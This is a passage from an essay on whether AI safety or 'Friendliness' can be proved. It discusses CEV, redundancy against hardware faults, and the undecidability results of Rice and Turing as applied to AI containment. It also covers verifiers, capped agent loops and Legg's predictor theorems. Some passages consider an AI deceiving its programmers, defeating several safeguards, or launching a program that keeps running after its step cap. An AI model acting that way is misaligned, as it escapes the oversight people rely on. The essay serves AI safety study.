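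People can agree on the minimum without having a formal definition of it. "Keep everyone alive" sounds uncontroversial, but a machine could satisfy it by keeping people in jars. Keiper and Schulman's examples show how a reasonable sentence can fail when a machine has to follow it exactly. They don't refute Muehlhauser and Bostrom, who argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) that encoding human values is challenging but may be possible.

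### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had stopped looking for a list of good outcomes long before Keiper and Schulman wrote. In 2004 he proposed that the AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished". He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. "Extrapolated" means that the AI projects how people's wishes would develop, and "coherent" means that it acts where the resulting wishes agree.

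In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he has to stop Steve from hurting others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred's hatred faded, the murder would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

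Goertzel replaces the murder in the story with a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie and says that she is smart and sexy, but the AI finds that she reminds him of his mother, and that without this unconscious attraction he would reject the marriage. The same reasoning implies that Fred doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel would be extremely wary of any being that told him what he really wanted in this way, and he expects that most people would be too.

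CEV helps with verification because nobody has to write down what is good. The specification describes a procedure for finding out, and a proof would show that the AI follows it. But somebody still has to specify the procedure, and Goertzel and Pitt object that there are many ways to turn CEV into a program, and that choosing between them would take subtle human judgements that nobody can make rigorous. They also see no strong reason to expect that people's extrapolated wishes would agree, or that the result would reflect human needs in a way humans could understand.

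Goertzel had some experimental evidence that extrapolation can go astray. He gave a reasoning program inconsistent sets of beliefs, and the program repaired each set by replacing one belief at a time with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes it ended up with beliefs very different from the original ones, even when a consistent set existed quite close to them. He grants that this is not exactly what CEV does, but a person's wishes might drift in the same way when an AI extrapolates them.

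His alternative, coherent aggregated volition, leaves out the extrapolation. The AI looks for a set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and similar on average to the sets that people actually hold. Goertzel acknowledges that the answer depends on choices such as which kind of average to use. Suppose that similarity is scored out of 10, and that one candidate set scores 10 with nine people and 0 with a tenth, while another scores 8 with all ten. The first has the higher ordinary average, 9 to 8. If the AI instead averages the cube roots of the scores and cubes the result, which gives more weight to the person left out, the second is higher, 8 to about 7.3. A proof could show that the AI computed either average correctly, but not which one it should have used. Goertzel does not claim that his method would make an AI provably beneficial, and he doubts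 that CEV would either.

### Faults in the hardware

Yudkowsky's restriction to the inside of a CPU avoids the problem of modelling the whole world, but it still assumes that the CPU works as its designers intended. De Garis attacked this assumption in an essay summarised in 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012). He expected future AIs to run on circuits so small that cosmic rays could alter them. An AI that was Friendly when switched on could then mutate and acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and by then it would be far more intelligent than the people trying to stop it.

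A proof about the original program does not cover the altered one, so de Garis is right that some risk remains. Yudkowsky agrees. In a comment on Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala's *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* (2013), a critique of the Singularity Institute's research, he writes that his method is "not 100% safe", but he gives no figure for the remaining risk. He most wants to remove the risk that builds up when each of a billion self-modifications has an independent chance of distorting the AI's goals. Even if that chance were one in a billion per change, the goals would survive all of the changes only about 37% of the time.

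Redundancy works well against cosmic rays, which seem to bring back this kind of separate, repeated risk. Suppose the AI keeps three copies of its goals on different chips and, at every modification, restores any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of damage between comparisons, the total risk over a billion modifications is about three in a billion.

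Redundancy helps much less with faults that affect all the copies at once, such as a mistake in the chip's design or deliberate tampering. In his sketch of an AI with a fixed architecture for keeping its goals, Goertzel assumes that nobody interferes with the hardware, which is a much bigger assumption than the absence of cosmic rays.

### Biasing the odds

Goertzel and Pitt respond to all these obstacles by giving up on guarantees and trying to make Friendliness more likely. Besides ethical teaching, stable goals and slow self-improvement, they recommend a community of AIs with similar ethics, which could correct any member that went wrong. They concede that this would fail if one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the others. Vaid's experiments suggest that it could also fail without such a jump. Most agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, although warnings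 from honest agents helped. Goertzel and Pitt also advise developing advanced AI sooner, while computers are slower and tools cruder, so that ethical theory has more time to keep up. In 2012 they thought AI was in no danger of outpacing the theory, but nobody could take that for granted in 2026.

Goertzel and Pitt's own programme has a verification problem. They aim for an AI that is "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly", but write that the size of their methods' effect seems impossible to estimate. If so, nobody could tell whether the methods had raised the chance of Friendliness from 50% to 90%, which would achieve the aim, or only from 1% to 2%.

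In an exchange that opens the draft paper *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, Goertzel recalls Anna Salamon's argument that a mind picked at random has effectively no chance of being Friendly. He answers that nobody is proposing to build a random mind. His reply is fair, but it leaves open how much better the chances are for a mind that is carefully designed and taught.

Goertzel proposed building early AIs and studying their ethics scientifically, in an essay that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. Hanson also thinks there is little chance that a provably Friendly design could constrain an AI that grew explosively. Experiments could supply some of the missing numbers for early systems, but those numbers might not hold for far more intelligent ones. Goertzel and Pitt warn against extrapolating from human history to a world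 that includes such minds.

In one of his 2010 posts, Goertzel suggests making the AI responsible for its own predictability. He models the AI and its environment as two systems, where the next state of each depends on the present state of both. People want the environment to score well on some measure of benefit, G, while the AI respects certain constraints. Goertzel says this problem is impossible to compute in general, so he looks for easier special cases. He would give the AI the goals of scoring well on G within the constraints and keeping it simple for others to estimate how well it will score. He also suggests requiring that the estimate stay simple enough for educated humans to understand.

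This plan is attractive because it treats verifiability as something to design for. But Goertzel expects the AI to modify its world as well as itself, and it could change the world to make its score easier to predict. A world is more predictable when people have fewer choices. Only G and the constraints would prevent the AI from limiting those choices, so the plan still depends on someone defining them well.

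If seeking a proof had only a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, Fox and Sotala would rather improve the odds with a strategy that has a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety. Multiplying the figures gives a 0.10 chance of a safe outcome for the proof and 0.16 for the imperfect strategy.

The multiplication makes sense only if "40% safety" means a 40% chance that all goes well, and if a strategy that fails to deliver leaves no chance of that. The result also depends heavily on the figures. If the imperfect strategy delivered 20% safety instead of 40%, it would score 0.08 and lose. Fox and Sotala chose the numbers to illustrate a point, and they warn in the same post that an intuitive probability estimate of 99% "really means" 70%.

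Yudkowsky rejects the 40%, replying that he has seen many safety ideas that their inventors thought had a 40% chance of working and that he knew had none. He thinks people who settle for such a figure never examine the problem closely enough to find the flaw. If he is right, the comparison is 0.10 against zero. His argument about a billion modifications supports this view for safety measures that must work again at each modification. It does not show that every informal measure must do so, and his confidence that the others fail too rests on his own judgement of ideas he does not list.

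The 10% may also be too high. Fox and Sotala expect teams that ignore safety to build advanced AI before anyone finishes a provably Friendly design. If the 10% is only the chance of completing the design, and a completed design has a one in four chance of being first, the chance of both is 2.5%. An imperfect strategy with a 40% chance of delivery would then need to provide only a little over 6% safety to do better.

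Fox and Sotala recommend developing theory and stopgap measures in parallel. They add that even a provably Friendly design would need the stopgaps, because implementing it would introduce errors and compromises. Yudkowsky accepts some stopgaps as fallbacks, such as a tripwire that suspends the AI when it starts looking for a way to deceive its programmers. He thinks their main use is to reveal that the core approach has failed and that the builders should abandon it, and he calls it suicidal to patch the problem and carry on.

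Commenters under the post also disagreed about how much protection several imperfect safeguards provide together. One pointed out that an AI is less likely to beat two of them than to beat either alone. Another expected a superhumanly intelligent AI to find a single weakness that would let it defeat them all. If two safeguards each miss one escape attempt in ten, together they miss one in a hundred when their failures are independent, but still one in ten when the same trick works on both.

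## Rice's theorem and the limits of checking arbitrary programs

Even with an exact definition of Friendliness and a complete model of the world, both of which Goertzel and Pitt found missing, nobody could write a program that checks every possible AI for Friendliness. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can answer certain yes-or-no questions about programs, and in 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs compute. Several writers have since argued from these results that people cannot verify that an AI is safe. Whether the theorems support that conclusion depends on which programs people need to check.

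### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to work out which will happen, given a program's code and its input. This is often easy, but Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that nobody can yet solve. It uses Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes:

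```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
open the safe
```

The program tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it ever reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, the safe stays closed forever. Anyone who could tell whether the loop ends would settle a question that has been open since 1742.

Turing proved that no single method settles every such case. Suppose a programmer has written a checker, H, that always finishes and correctly predicts whether any given program halts on any given input. Programs are text, so a program can take another program's code, or even its own, as input. The programmer could then write a program, D, that takes a program's code and uses H to predict whether that program halts on its own code. D loops forever if H predicts that the program halts, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever.

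When D runs on its own code, it loops if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable. The term applies to the whole family of cases, and people can still settle many of them individually. For example, if someone proved Goldbach's conjecture, we would know that the program above never opens the safe. If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm this, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will run forever.

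### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied Turing's result to AI, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their paper in 2021. They assume the best case, in which people can state in code a perfectly reliable strategy for preventing harm. They then ask whether a checker could tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. They prove that it could not:

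1. Suppose that there is a perfect harm-checker, which always finishes and is always right.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program that first runs P in isolation, where it can affect nothing outside the computer, and then does something definitely harmful.
3. If P halts, the new program goes on to do the harm. If P runs forever, the new program never gets that far and is harmless.
4. The harm-checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether P halts.
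5. This works for every P, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

Nobody has to run the new program, because the checker needs only its code. The proof's only ethical assumptions are that at least one action is definitely harmful and that a sealed-off calculation is not, so disputes about cases such as ice cream and armed robots do not affect it.

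Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. They define containing it as stopping it when there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise, so a box that blocks everything does not count. They connect the theorem with superintelligence by assuming that such an AI could run any other program as part of its work. This assumption is reasonable, since an ordinary laptop with enough memory can do this too.

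But a system that can run any program may still be predictable in the respects that matter. For example, a web browser might run whatever code a page contains, but only in a sealed compartment with no instruction for deleting the user's files. If its designers have proved that code cannot escape the compartment, they know that no page can delete those files, even though they cannot know what every page will compute. The harmful program in the undecidability proof can do harm only because its author included a harmful instruction.

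Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that an AI meant to deal with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. This is a serious point about usefulness, since an AI worth having must act on the world or at least talk to people, and nobody has a list of all the harmful things it might do or say. But that problem comes from the lack of a definition of harm, and their proof assumes that one exists. Even Yampolskiy, who shares their pessimism, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that they establish their result "but only for arbitrary programs".

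The busy beaver, an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues, has since shown how much people can find out about an undecidable problem. A busy beaver is a program that, starting from blank memory, writes the most symbols of any halping program of its size. No method identifies the busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, there were still about 40 programs with five internal states that researchers believed ran forever but could not prove did so. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The longest-running five-state program that halts does so after 47,176,870 steps.

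### What Rice's theorem covers

Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property depends only on the output, if any, that a program gives for each input. A non-trivial property is one that some programs have and others lack. For example, whether a program outputs the letter X for at least one input is undecidable. Whether a program has fewer than 100 lines is not a semantic property, and anyone can decide it by counting the lines.

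The proof resembles the one about harm. Suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property in question. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Since the property is non-trivial, some program Q has it. To test whether a program P halts, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then behaves just like Q. The new program has the property exactly when P halts, so anyone who could decide whether programs have the property could solve the halting problem.

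The physicist Matthew Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that many properties people want from an AI are not semantic. He imagines one program that writes a secret into its memory, erases it, and then gives a harmless answer, and another that gives the same answer without ever writing down the secret. Their outputs are identical, but an observer with access to the memory could learn the secret from the first program, so only the second is properly contained. Speed can also matter. An AI driving a bus full of children may have less than a second to avoid a cliff, and a program that makes the right choice a minute later is too late. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment or morality is decidable.

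Even where Rice's theorem does not apply, a direct proof can often show that a property is undecidable. Suppose that an acceptable program must answer promptly, but may take longer for longer inputs. Take any program P, and write a second program that runs P for as many steps as there are characters in the input. If P has halted by then, the second program gives a harmful answer, and otherwise it gives a harmless one. The second program is always prompt. It is harmless on every input only if P never halts, because otherwise a long enough input gives P time to finish. A checker that could recognise the harmless programs among the prompt ones would therefore solve the halting problem, so requiring speed does not by itself make safety decidable.

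In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list Rice's theorem among more than forty claimed limits on AI from logic, economics, control theory and other fields. They treat two of these limits as corollaries of the theorem. One is that people cannot contain a superintelligence by recognising its harmful plans in advance, and the other is that there are fundamental limits to verifying software and intelligent agents. They mark which entries have rigorous proofs, and they give a lower mark to Yampolskiy's own argument that AI is uncontrollable, commenting that it holds "under degenerate conditions".

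Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever prove an AI 100% safe, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. The first claim does not follow from Rice's theorem, because the theorem leaves open what someone could prove about a particular program. They also argue for it on the grounds that an AI exists in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. This argument is much the same as Goertzel's worry about incomplete physics, and it supports their conclusion better than the theorem does.

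### Waser and Yudkowsky on learning and proof

Mark Waser, who expected advanced AI to be Friendly anyway, published an exchange with Yudkowsky about Rice's theorem. Waser argued that a system can have unbounded learning or provable properties, but not both. His reasoning was presumably that a system able to learn anything might come to behave like any program, and nobody can check every program. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and that designers can choose a program they can prove things about.

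Waser's dichotomy is false. A chess program could keep storing games and revising its strategy indefinitely, while a short routine checks each move against a list of the legal ones before it is played and, if the move is not on the list, plays the first legal move instead. Nobody can predict how the program will play in ten years, but anyone who reads the routine can prove that the program will never play an illegal move, because the proof does not depend on how it chooses its moves.

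The proof assumes that the learning part cannot alter the routine. If the program could rewrite all of its own code, its designers would also need to show that every later version keeps the routine, and self-reference makes that harder. The proof also covers only moves on the board, so a program with an internet connection might find some other way to cheat.

Waser could make the weaker claim that an unbounded learner cannot be proved to have the properties people care about most. Legality in chess is easy to prove because the rules are short and complete, and nobody has comparable rules for Friendliness. But that obstacle is the lack of a definition, and it would remain even if the AI had stopped learning.

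Yudkowsky's reply is correct, but it helps only those who build their system around a proof from the start. Suppose that a company trains a neural network until it performs well and then asks whether it is safe. The network is not an arbitrary program, so Rice's theorem doesn't show that verifying it is impossible. But the company didn't choose the network for its provability, so Yudkowsky's reply gives no reason to expect that anyone will find a proof.

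### Computers with finite memory

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Robin Lee Powell (2009) raised this point on the SL4 mailing list in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, and summarised a published proof that halting is decidable on a finite machine. Such a machine has a limited number of possible states, N. An observer runs the program and records each state. If a state recurs, the program will loop forever, because the machine is deterministic and receives no new input. Within N steps, the program must either halt or repeat a state.

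The trouble is that N doubles with each additional bit of memory, so a memory of *b* bits has 2^*b* states. A supercomputer that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago, would by now have checked about 4 × 10^35 states, or roughly 2^118. That is enough to check every state of a memory of 118 bits, which is less than 15 bytes.

Powell conceded that the method is usually impractical for a whole program, but he thought it would work on small components that each use a few mebibytes of memory. He seems to have been optimistic because his formula mistakenly squares the number of bits instead of raising two to that power. For one mebibyte, which is about 8.4 million bits, squaring gives around 70 trillion states, which a large computer could handle, but the correct number has more than 2.5 million digits.

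His advice to divide a program into parts is still good if people reason about the parts instead of listing their states, as Myreen and Carneiro did with their circuit in the Game of Life. Reasoning can quickly answer questions that exhaustive checking can't. For example, if a program counts from 0 to 2^300 and then opens the safe, no computer could ever check this by running it, but anyone who reads the code can see that the program is written to open the safe when it finishes counting.

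A time limit has the same drawback as a memory limit. To find out what a program does in its first million steps, a checker can run it for a million steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. If a checker always finished early, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then, in the time left over, does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

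Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives another answer to the finite-memory reply. He accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, although checking it may take far too long. But he thinks an AI that modifies itself needs a guarantee that holds for whatever finite hardware it may later use, and he argues that no algorithm can provide such a guarantee in general.

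His argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. One can write out any computation that halts as a finite table with a row for each step, and write a sentence in formal logic that describes a correct table for a given program. Some finite table fits that description exactly when the program halts. A procedure that could confirm every true claim of the form "no finite table fits this description" could therefore identify every program that runs forever. That would solve the halting problem, because waiting is enough to identify the programs that halt.

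Gumbau Mezquita is right that checking one machine at a time would not protect people from an AI that keeps moving to bigger machines. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, shows only that no method works in every case. Particular proofs can still cover every size. The proof about the glider holds for any number of steps, and the proof about legal chess moves holds no matter how much memory the program acquires.

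### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

Turing's H had to answer every question correctly. Engineers usually settle for a sound verifier, one that never approves a bad program but may answer "don't know" when it cannot decide. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a verifier.

A simple sound verifier might approve a program only if its code contains no instruction to open the safe and no means of creating one. It always finishes and never approves a program that opens the safe, but it fails to approve many harmless ones. It would not approve the Goldbach program, which may well be harmless, or a program that opens the safe only if 1 = 2, which is certainly harmless. A better verifier could recognise that the second program is harmless. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a verifier that approves nothing is also sound.

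Pérez-Acle shows that every sound verifier fails to approve some safe program. The proof uses a program that searches for the verifier's approval of its own code and opens the safe if it finds that approval. If the verifier approved this program, the program would open the safe, so a sound verifier cannot approve it. Without approval, the program searches forever and never opens the safe. It is therefore a safe program that the verifier fails to approve, and it only needs to be slightly longer than the verifier's rules.

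Hardly anyone would want to run such a program, so losing it matters little. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the difficulty comes from adversarial cases, not typical ones. Even if a hostile AI writes the programs, it cannot trick a sound verifier into approving one that breaks the verifier's rules. At worst it can submit harmless programs that the verifier won't approve, which wastes people's time but does not endanger them.

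Positive duties are harder to check than prohibitions. If a program breaks the rule "never open the safe", someone who keeps watching will eventually see it happen. But watching can't show that a program has broken the rule "every customer must eventually get an answer", because a customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow. Pérez-Acle proves that no error-free procedure can identify every program that breaks this second rule, and that none can identify every program that keeps it. Friendliness includes duties of this kind because a Friendly AI is supposed to help people as well as avoid hurting them, and a verifier that checked only the prohibitions would approve an AI that did nothing.

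A programmer can make a program much easier to verify by supplying a proof with it, an approach called proof-carrying code. The search for a proof can take years and may never succeed, but checking a finished proof always ends, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. The programmer, who presumably had some reason to expect the program to behave, has the hard work of turning that reason into a proof. If the programmer cannot do so, the user can refuse to run the program, which would be little loss in the case of the Goldbach program.

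### Guaranteeing alignment by architecture

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that builders should guarantee alignment through an AI's architecture instead of trying to establish it afterwards. They imagine a judge, a program that labels each of an AI's outputs as acceptable or unacceptable for the input the AI received. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for an arbitrary AI whether the judge would accept all its outputs. But builders can construct infinitely many AIs whose outputs are certain to be acceptable if they start with a few components that they have proved to have this property and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

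The argument here for designing safety in uses the same mathematics that Alfonseca and colleagues had used to argue that containment is impossible. Rice's theorem supports the claim that builders who want to be able to prove their AI is safe should plan for the proof from the beginning, because no general method will supply one later. It does not support Yudkowsky's claim that Friendliness has to be designed in, because an AI built with no thought of proof might still turn out to be benevolent.

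The simplest architecture that Melo and colleagues propose is a filter like the one in the chess program. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default that the judge accepts. This works for any model that always finishes, even if nobody understands its internals, but the guarantee is only as good as the judge. They admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output. A chatbot can usually decline to answer, but a self-driving car at motorway speed may have no default action that is safe in all traffic.

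A filter cannot judge an answer until the AI produces one, so Melo and colleagues also require the AI to always halt within a limited number of steps. They want the limit to be small enough to make checking practical, and suggest about 2^80 possibilities instead of 2^1,000,000. The imaginary supercomputer would check 2^80 possibilities in two weeks, whereas 2^1,000,000 is a number with 301,030 digits. In the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), they compare the limit to mortality in living things.

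They write that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but halting alone is not enough. The prompt program in the reply to Fox halts on every input, but no method can decide in general whether programs like it are harmless. The AI must be guaranteed to halt within a fixed number of steps that does not grow with the input. It can then read only a limited amount of input before it stops, which leaves a finite number of cases to check.

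Melo and colleagues describe two ways to make an AI stop. One is a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps. The other is a reward function with a penalty that grows until it exceeds any reward the AI could earn by continuing. The counter is much better, because the penalty stops the AI only if the AI actually pursues the reward function people gave it, and whether it does is what they were trying to verify.

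In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) instead argue from undecidability that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI, and that people should manage it by keeping a variety of agents with different goals so that no single agent dominates. They ran ten debates among language models on ethical questions, assigning some participants to argue against the emerging consensus. Openly available models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones, and the researchers regard this diversity as a source of resilience.

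The halting problem alone does not justify the step from undecidable misalignment to inevitable misalignment. Some AIs could be aligned even if no test can identify every misaligned one, just as some programs halt even though no test can identify every program that runs forever. The debates are also weak evidence of safety, because they measured changes of opinion rather than harm. Vaid's experiments on cheating show that being easy to influence can also make a group worse.

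### Where today's systems fall

A typical neural network computes its output with a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so a single pass always ends. If the input also has a fixed length, someone could in principle try every input and see whether a judge accepts all the outputs. This is impractical because even a message of sixteen characters, at eight bits each, has 2^128 possible values, hundreds of times more than the supercomputer could have tried since the Big Bang. Some methods avoid trying the inputs one by one, but Großmann cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that the general problem is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward networks, so probably no method is fast on all of them.

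A language model writes a text by adding a word or part of a word in each pass until it produces a marker that ends the text. Nothing guarantees that the marker will appear, so developers stop the model after a set number of passes. To improve a model's reasoning, some developers also use software that adds the word "Wait" when the model is about to finish and makes it continue.

An agent's software calls the model in a loop, storing notes, running code, and feeding the results into the next call. Melo and colleagues point out that this loop need not end even if every call to the model does. If the agent's memory can also grow without limit, the agent can carry out any computation, and whether such agents will ever do harm is undecidable in general. Capping the number of calls makes the question decidable in principle, but only if the cap covers everything the agent starts. Otherwise, the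 agent could launch a program on another computer just before its last permitted step, and that program could keep running after the agent stopped.

People cannot verify today's agents because they lack a precise statement of what to prove and an understanding of the trained network that would let them prove it. The halting problem in its strict form is not the obstacle, since every real agent runs on finite hardware with a finite budget. Rice's theorem matters more for the code that agents write. Yudkowsky's point that designers choose their own programs does not help a gatekeeper that checks an agent's code before it runs, because the agent chooses what to submit. The agent's owners can still require a proof with every program and reject any program that lacks one. How much useful work the agent could then do depends on how often useful programs have proofs that it can find, which Rice's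 theorem does not settle.

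## Theorems that set proven safety against general ability

Rice's theorem applies to programs regardless of their intelligence. Some researchers have looked for a limit more closely tied to intelligence, so that the more capable an AI is, the less anyone can prove about it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved an early result of this kind in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006).

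### Powerful predictors are complex

Legg studied programs that predict the next digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Each sequence is the output of some program, and the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, its predictions are always right.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence 010101... has a low complexity because a very short program can print it. A sequence that begins with a million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because any program for it has to contain the tosses in some form. Changing the programming language changes these figures by at most a fixed amount. Predictors are programs too, so the same measure applies to them.

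A complex sequence may still be easy to learn. A program that always predicts 0 will get about half of the coin tosses wrong and everything after them right. But every predictor fails on some sequence. Writing down the opposite of each prediction, and feeding that digit back to the predictor before it makes the next one, produces a sequence on which the predictor gets every digit wrong. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

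Legg deduces that a powerful predictor must be complex. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It never learns its contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*. The predictor can be only slightly simpler than that sequence, so the predictor's complexity must be at least about *n*.

Such predictors exist for every *n*, and Legg shows how to build them. The predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits in parallel. Some number of these programs, *h*, will keep producing digits forever. At each stage, the predictor waits until *h* programs have produced enough digits, then copies the next digit from one that agrees with the sequence so far. The only difficult part is finding *h*, which no general method can compute. For *n* = 2,000, there are fewer than 2^2,001 possible values of *h*, and one of them gives a predictor that learns every sequence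 of complexity up to 2,000, but it is difficult to prove which one.

Legg proves that above some threshold of complexity, nobody can prove that a particular program is a powerful predictor. The proof needs axioms that prove nothing false about predictors, though Legg assumes only that they are consistent. If such axioms proved that some program learns every sequence of complexity up to a million, a search program could list all the proofs from the axioms until it found one like this, and print the program that the proof is about. The search program would have to contain only the axioms, some instructions and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write down. The printed predictor would therefore have a short description, and so a low complexity. But a predictor that learns all those sequences must have a complexity of about a million, so there is no such proof. For reasonable choices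 of axioms and programming language, Legg puts the threshold at about 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of text.

### Gödel's theorem and the reach of Legg's

Legg's argument is a variation on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. For any consistent system of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic and that a computer could list, Gödel constructed a sentence, G, that is true exactly when the axioms do not prove it. He did this by coding statements about proofs as statements about numbers. If the axioms proved G, they would also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G, so they would be inconsistent. Since they are consistent, they do not prove G, and G is therefore true. Gödel also showed that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency.

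Gödel's G is of little interest outside logic, but Legg's unprovable statements are about an ability that AI designers might want. The blog Nintil inferred from them in 2016 that no algorithm powerful enough to be interesting can be proven to work. This goes too far, because Legg also proves that one short program learns every sequence that a computer can generate reasonably fast. Here "reasonably fast" means only that, from some point on, reaching the *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps. At that pace, the imaginary supercomputer that has been running since the Big Bang would only now have reached the 118th digit. The sequences that need complex predictors are therefore practically impossible to compute, and an AI is unlikely to encounter one.

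The short program is also useless in practice, because it would need more than 10^60 steps to reach the 100th digit. This shows that for realistic sequences, speed is a bigger obstacle than provability. A fast predictor still has a contrary sequence that is nearly as fast to generate, so some limit remains even when computation time is taken into account. Legg thought a realistic theory would have to restrict both the predictors and the sequences, and would be much harder to work out.

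He expected the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental, which is largely how companies build AI in 2026. But his theorems are about ability, not safety, and a program's complexity does not necessarily prevent a proof that it never switches off its own alarm.

### Legg's sketch about Friendliness

On 15 September 2006 Legg published a blog post called *Unprovability of Friendly AI*, which later writers describe secondhand. According to Bill Hibbard's *Open Source AI*, Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that the AI's intentions would stay friendly. A Nintil post reports that Legg's proof sketch "wasn't solid" in the end.

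Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sided with Legg. He argued that intentions must exist in some physical form, so nobody can prove that an AI will keep its intentions without proving that it can control the part of the world that holds them. This shows that Yudkowsky's proof would need a premise about hardware, which he had more or less granted, but not that the premise is doubtful. An engineer can have excellent evidence that a memory chip will keep its contents without being able to say what the computer will achieve. Hibbard concluded that AI designs should be open source so that many people could look for flaws. He thought this would help even if someone had a proof of Friendliness, because mathematical proofs often contain errors and publication is the best way to find them.

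### Proofs that take power for granted

A reader of the Nintil post who knew the outline of Legg's sketch took its main idea to be that proving an AI both powerful and safe would include proving it powerful, which incompleteness rules out. The reader answered that a proof can instead show that if the AI is powerful, it is safe. Unlike a proof of "A and B", a proof of "if A, then B" does not have to establish A, and Legg's theorem places no limit on such conditional proofs.

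Many safety proofs require no assumption about ability. A chess program with a legality check can be proven never to make an illegal move, however badly it plays. An assumption about ability helps when the system needs skill to be safe. Suppose engineers prove that a driverless car will never hit a pedestrian as long as its forecasts of people's positions are never wrong by more than a metre. They cannot prove that the forecasts are this accurate, but they can measure how often they fail. If the forecasts are wrong by more than a metre once in a million kilometres, the proof guarantees no more than one collision per million kilometres.

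A theorem about perfect reasoners covers no real AI, which matters for Friendliness because an AI that falls slightly short of perfect reasoning could still be powerful enough to do great damage. The reader on Nintil suggested that results about ideal agents would almost certainly carry over to real ones, and gave an example from MIRI. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. MIRI researchers had proved that certain agents with unlimited computing power cooperate when they can read each other's source code and play against an equivalent copy.

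The result does not automatically carry over to agents with limited computing power, because such agents cooperate based on what they can prove about each other, and a weaker agent may fail to find the proof. MIRI's researchers wrote a separate paper to get a similar result for these limited agents. Nintil's author replied that he still saw a big gap between simple agents in simple games and a full AI. He later added a note to the post saying he had become more optimistic about Friendly AI.

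### Safe, trusted and general

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, September 2025) proves that no AI can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, as it defines those terms. The systems it considers either answer a problem or abstain. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

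Their main example is the problem of whether a given program always halts. Let A be the AI, and suppose for now that it always gives an answer and is not random. Panigrahy and Sharan adapt the trick from Turing's proof and write a program that does the opposite of what A predicts:

```
program G:
    if A's verdict on G is "halts":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

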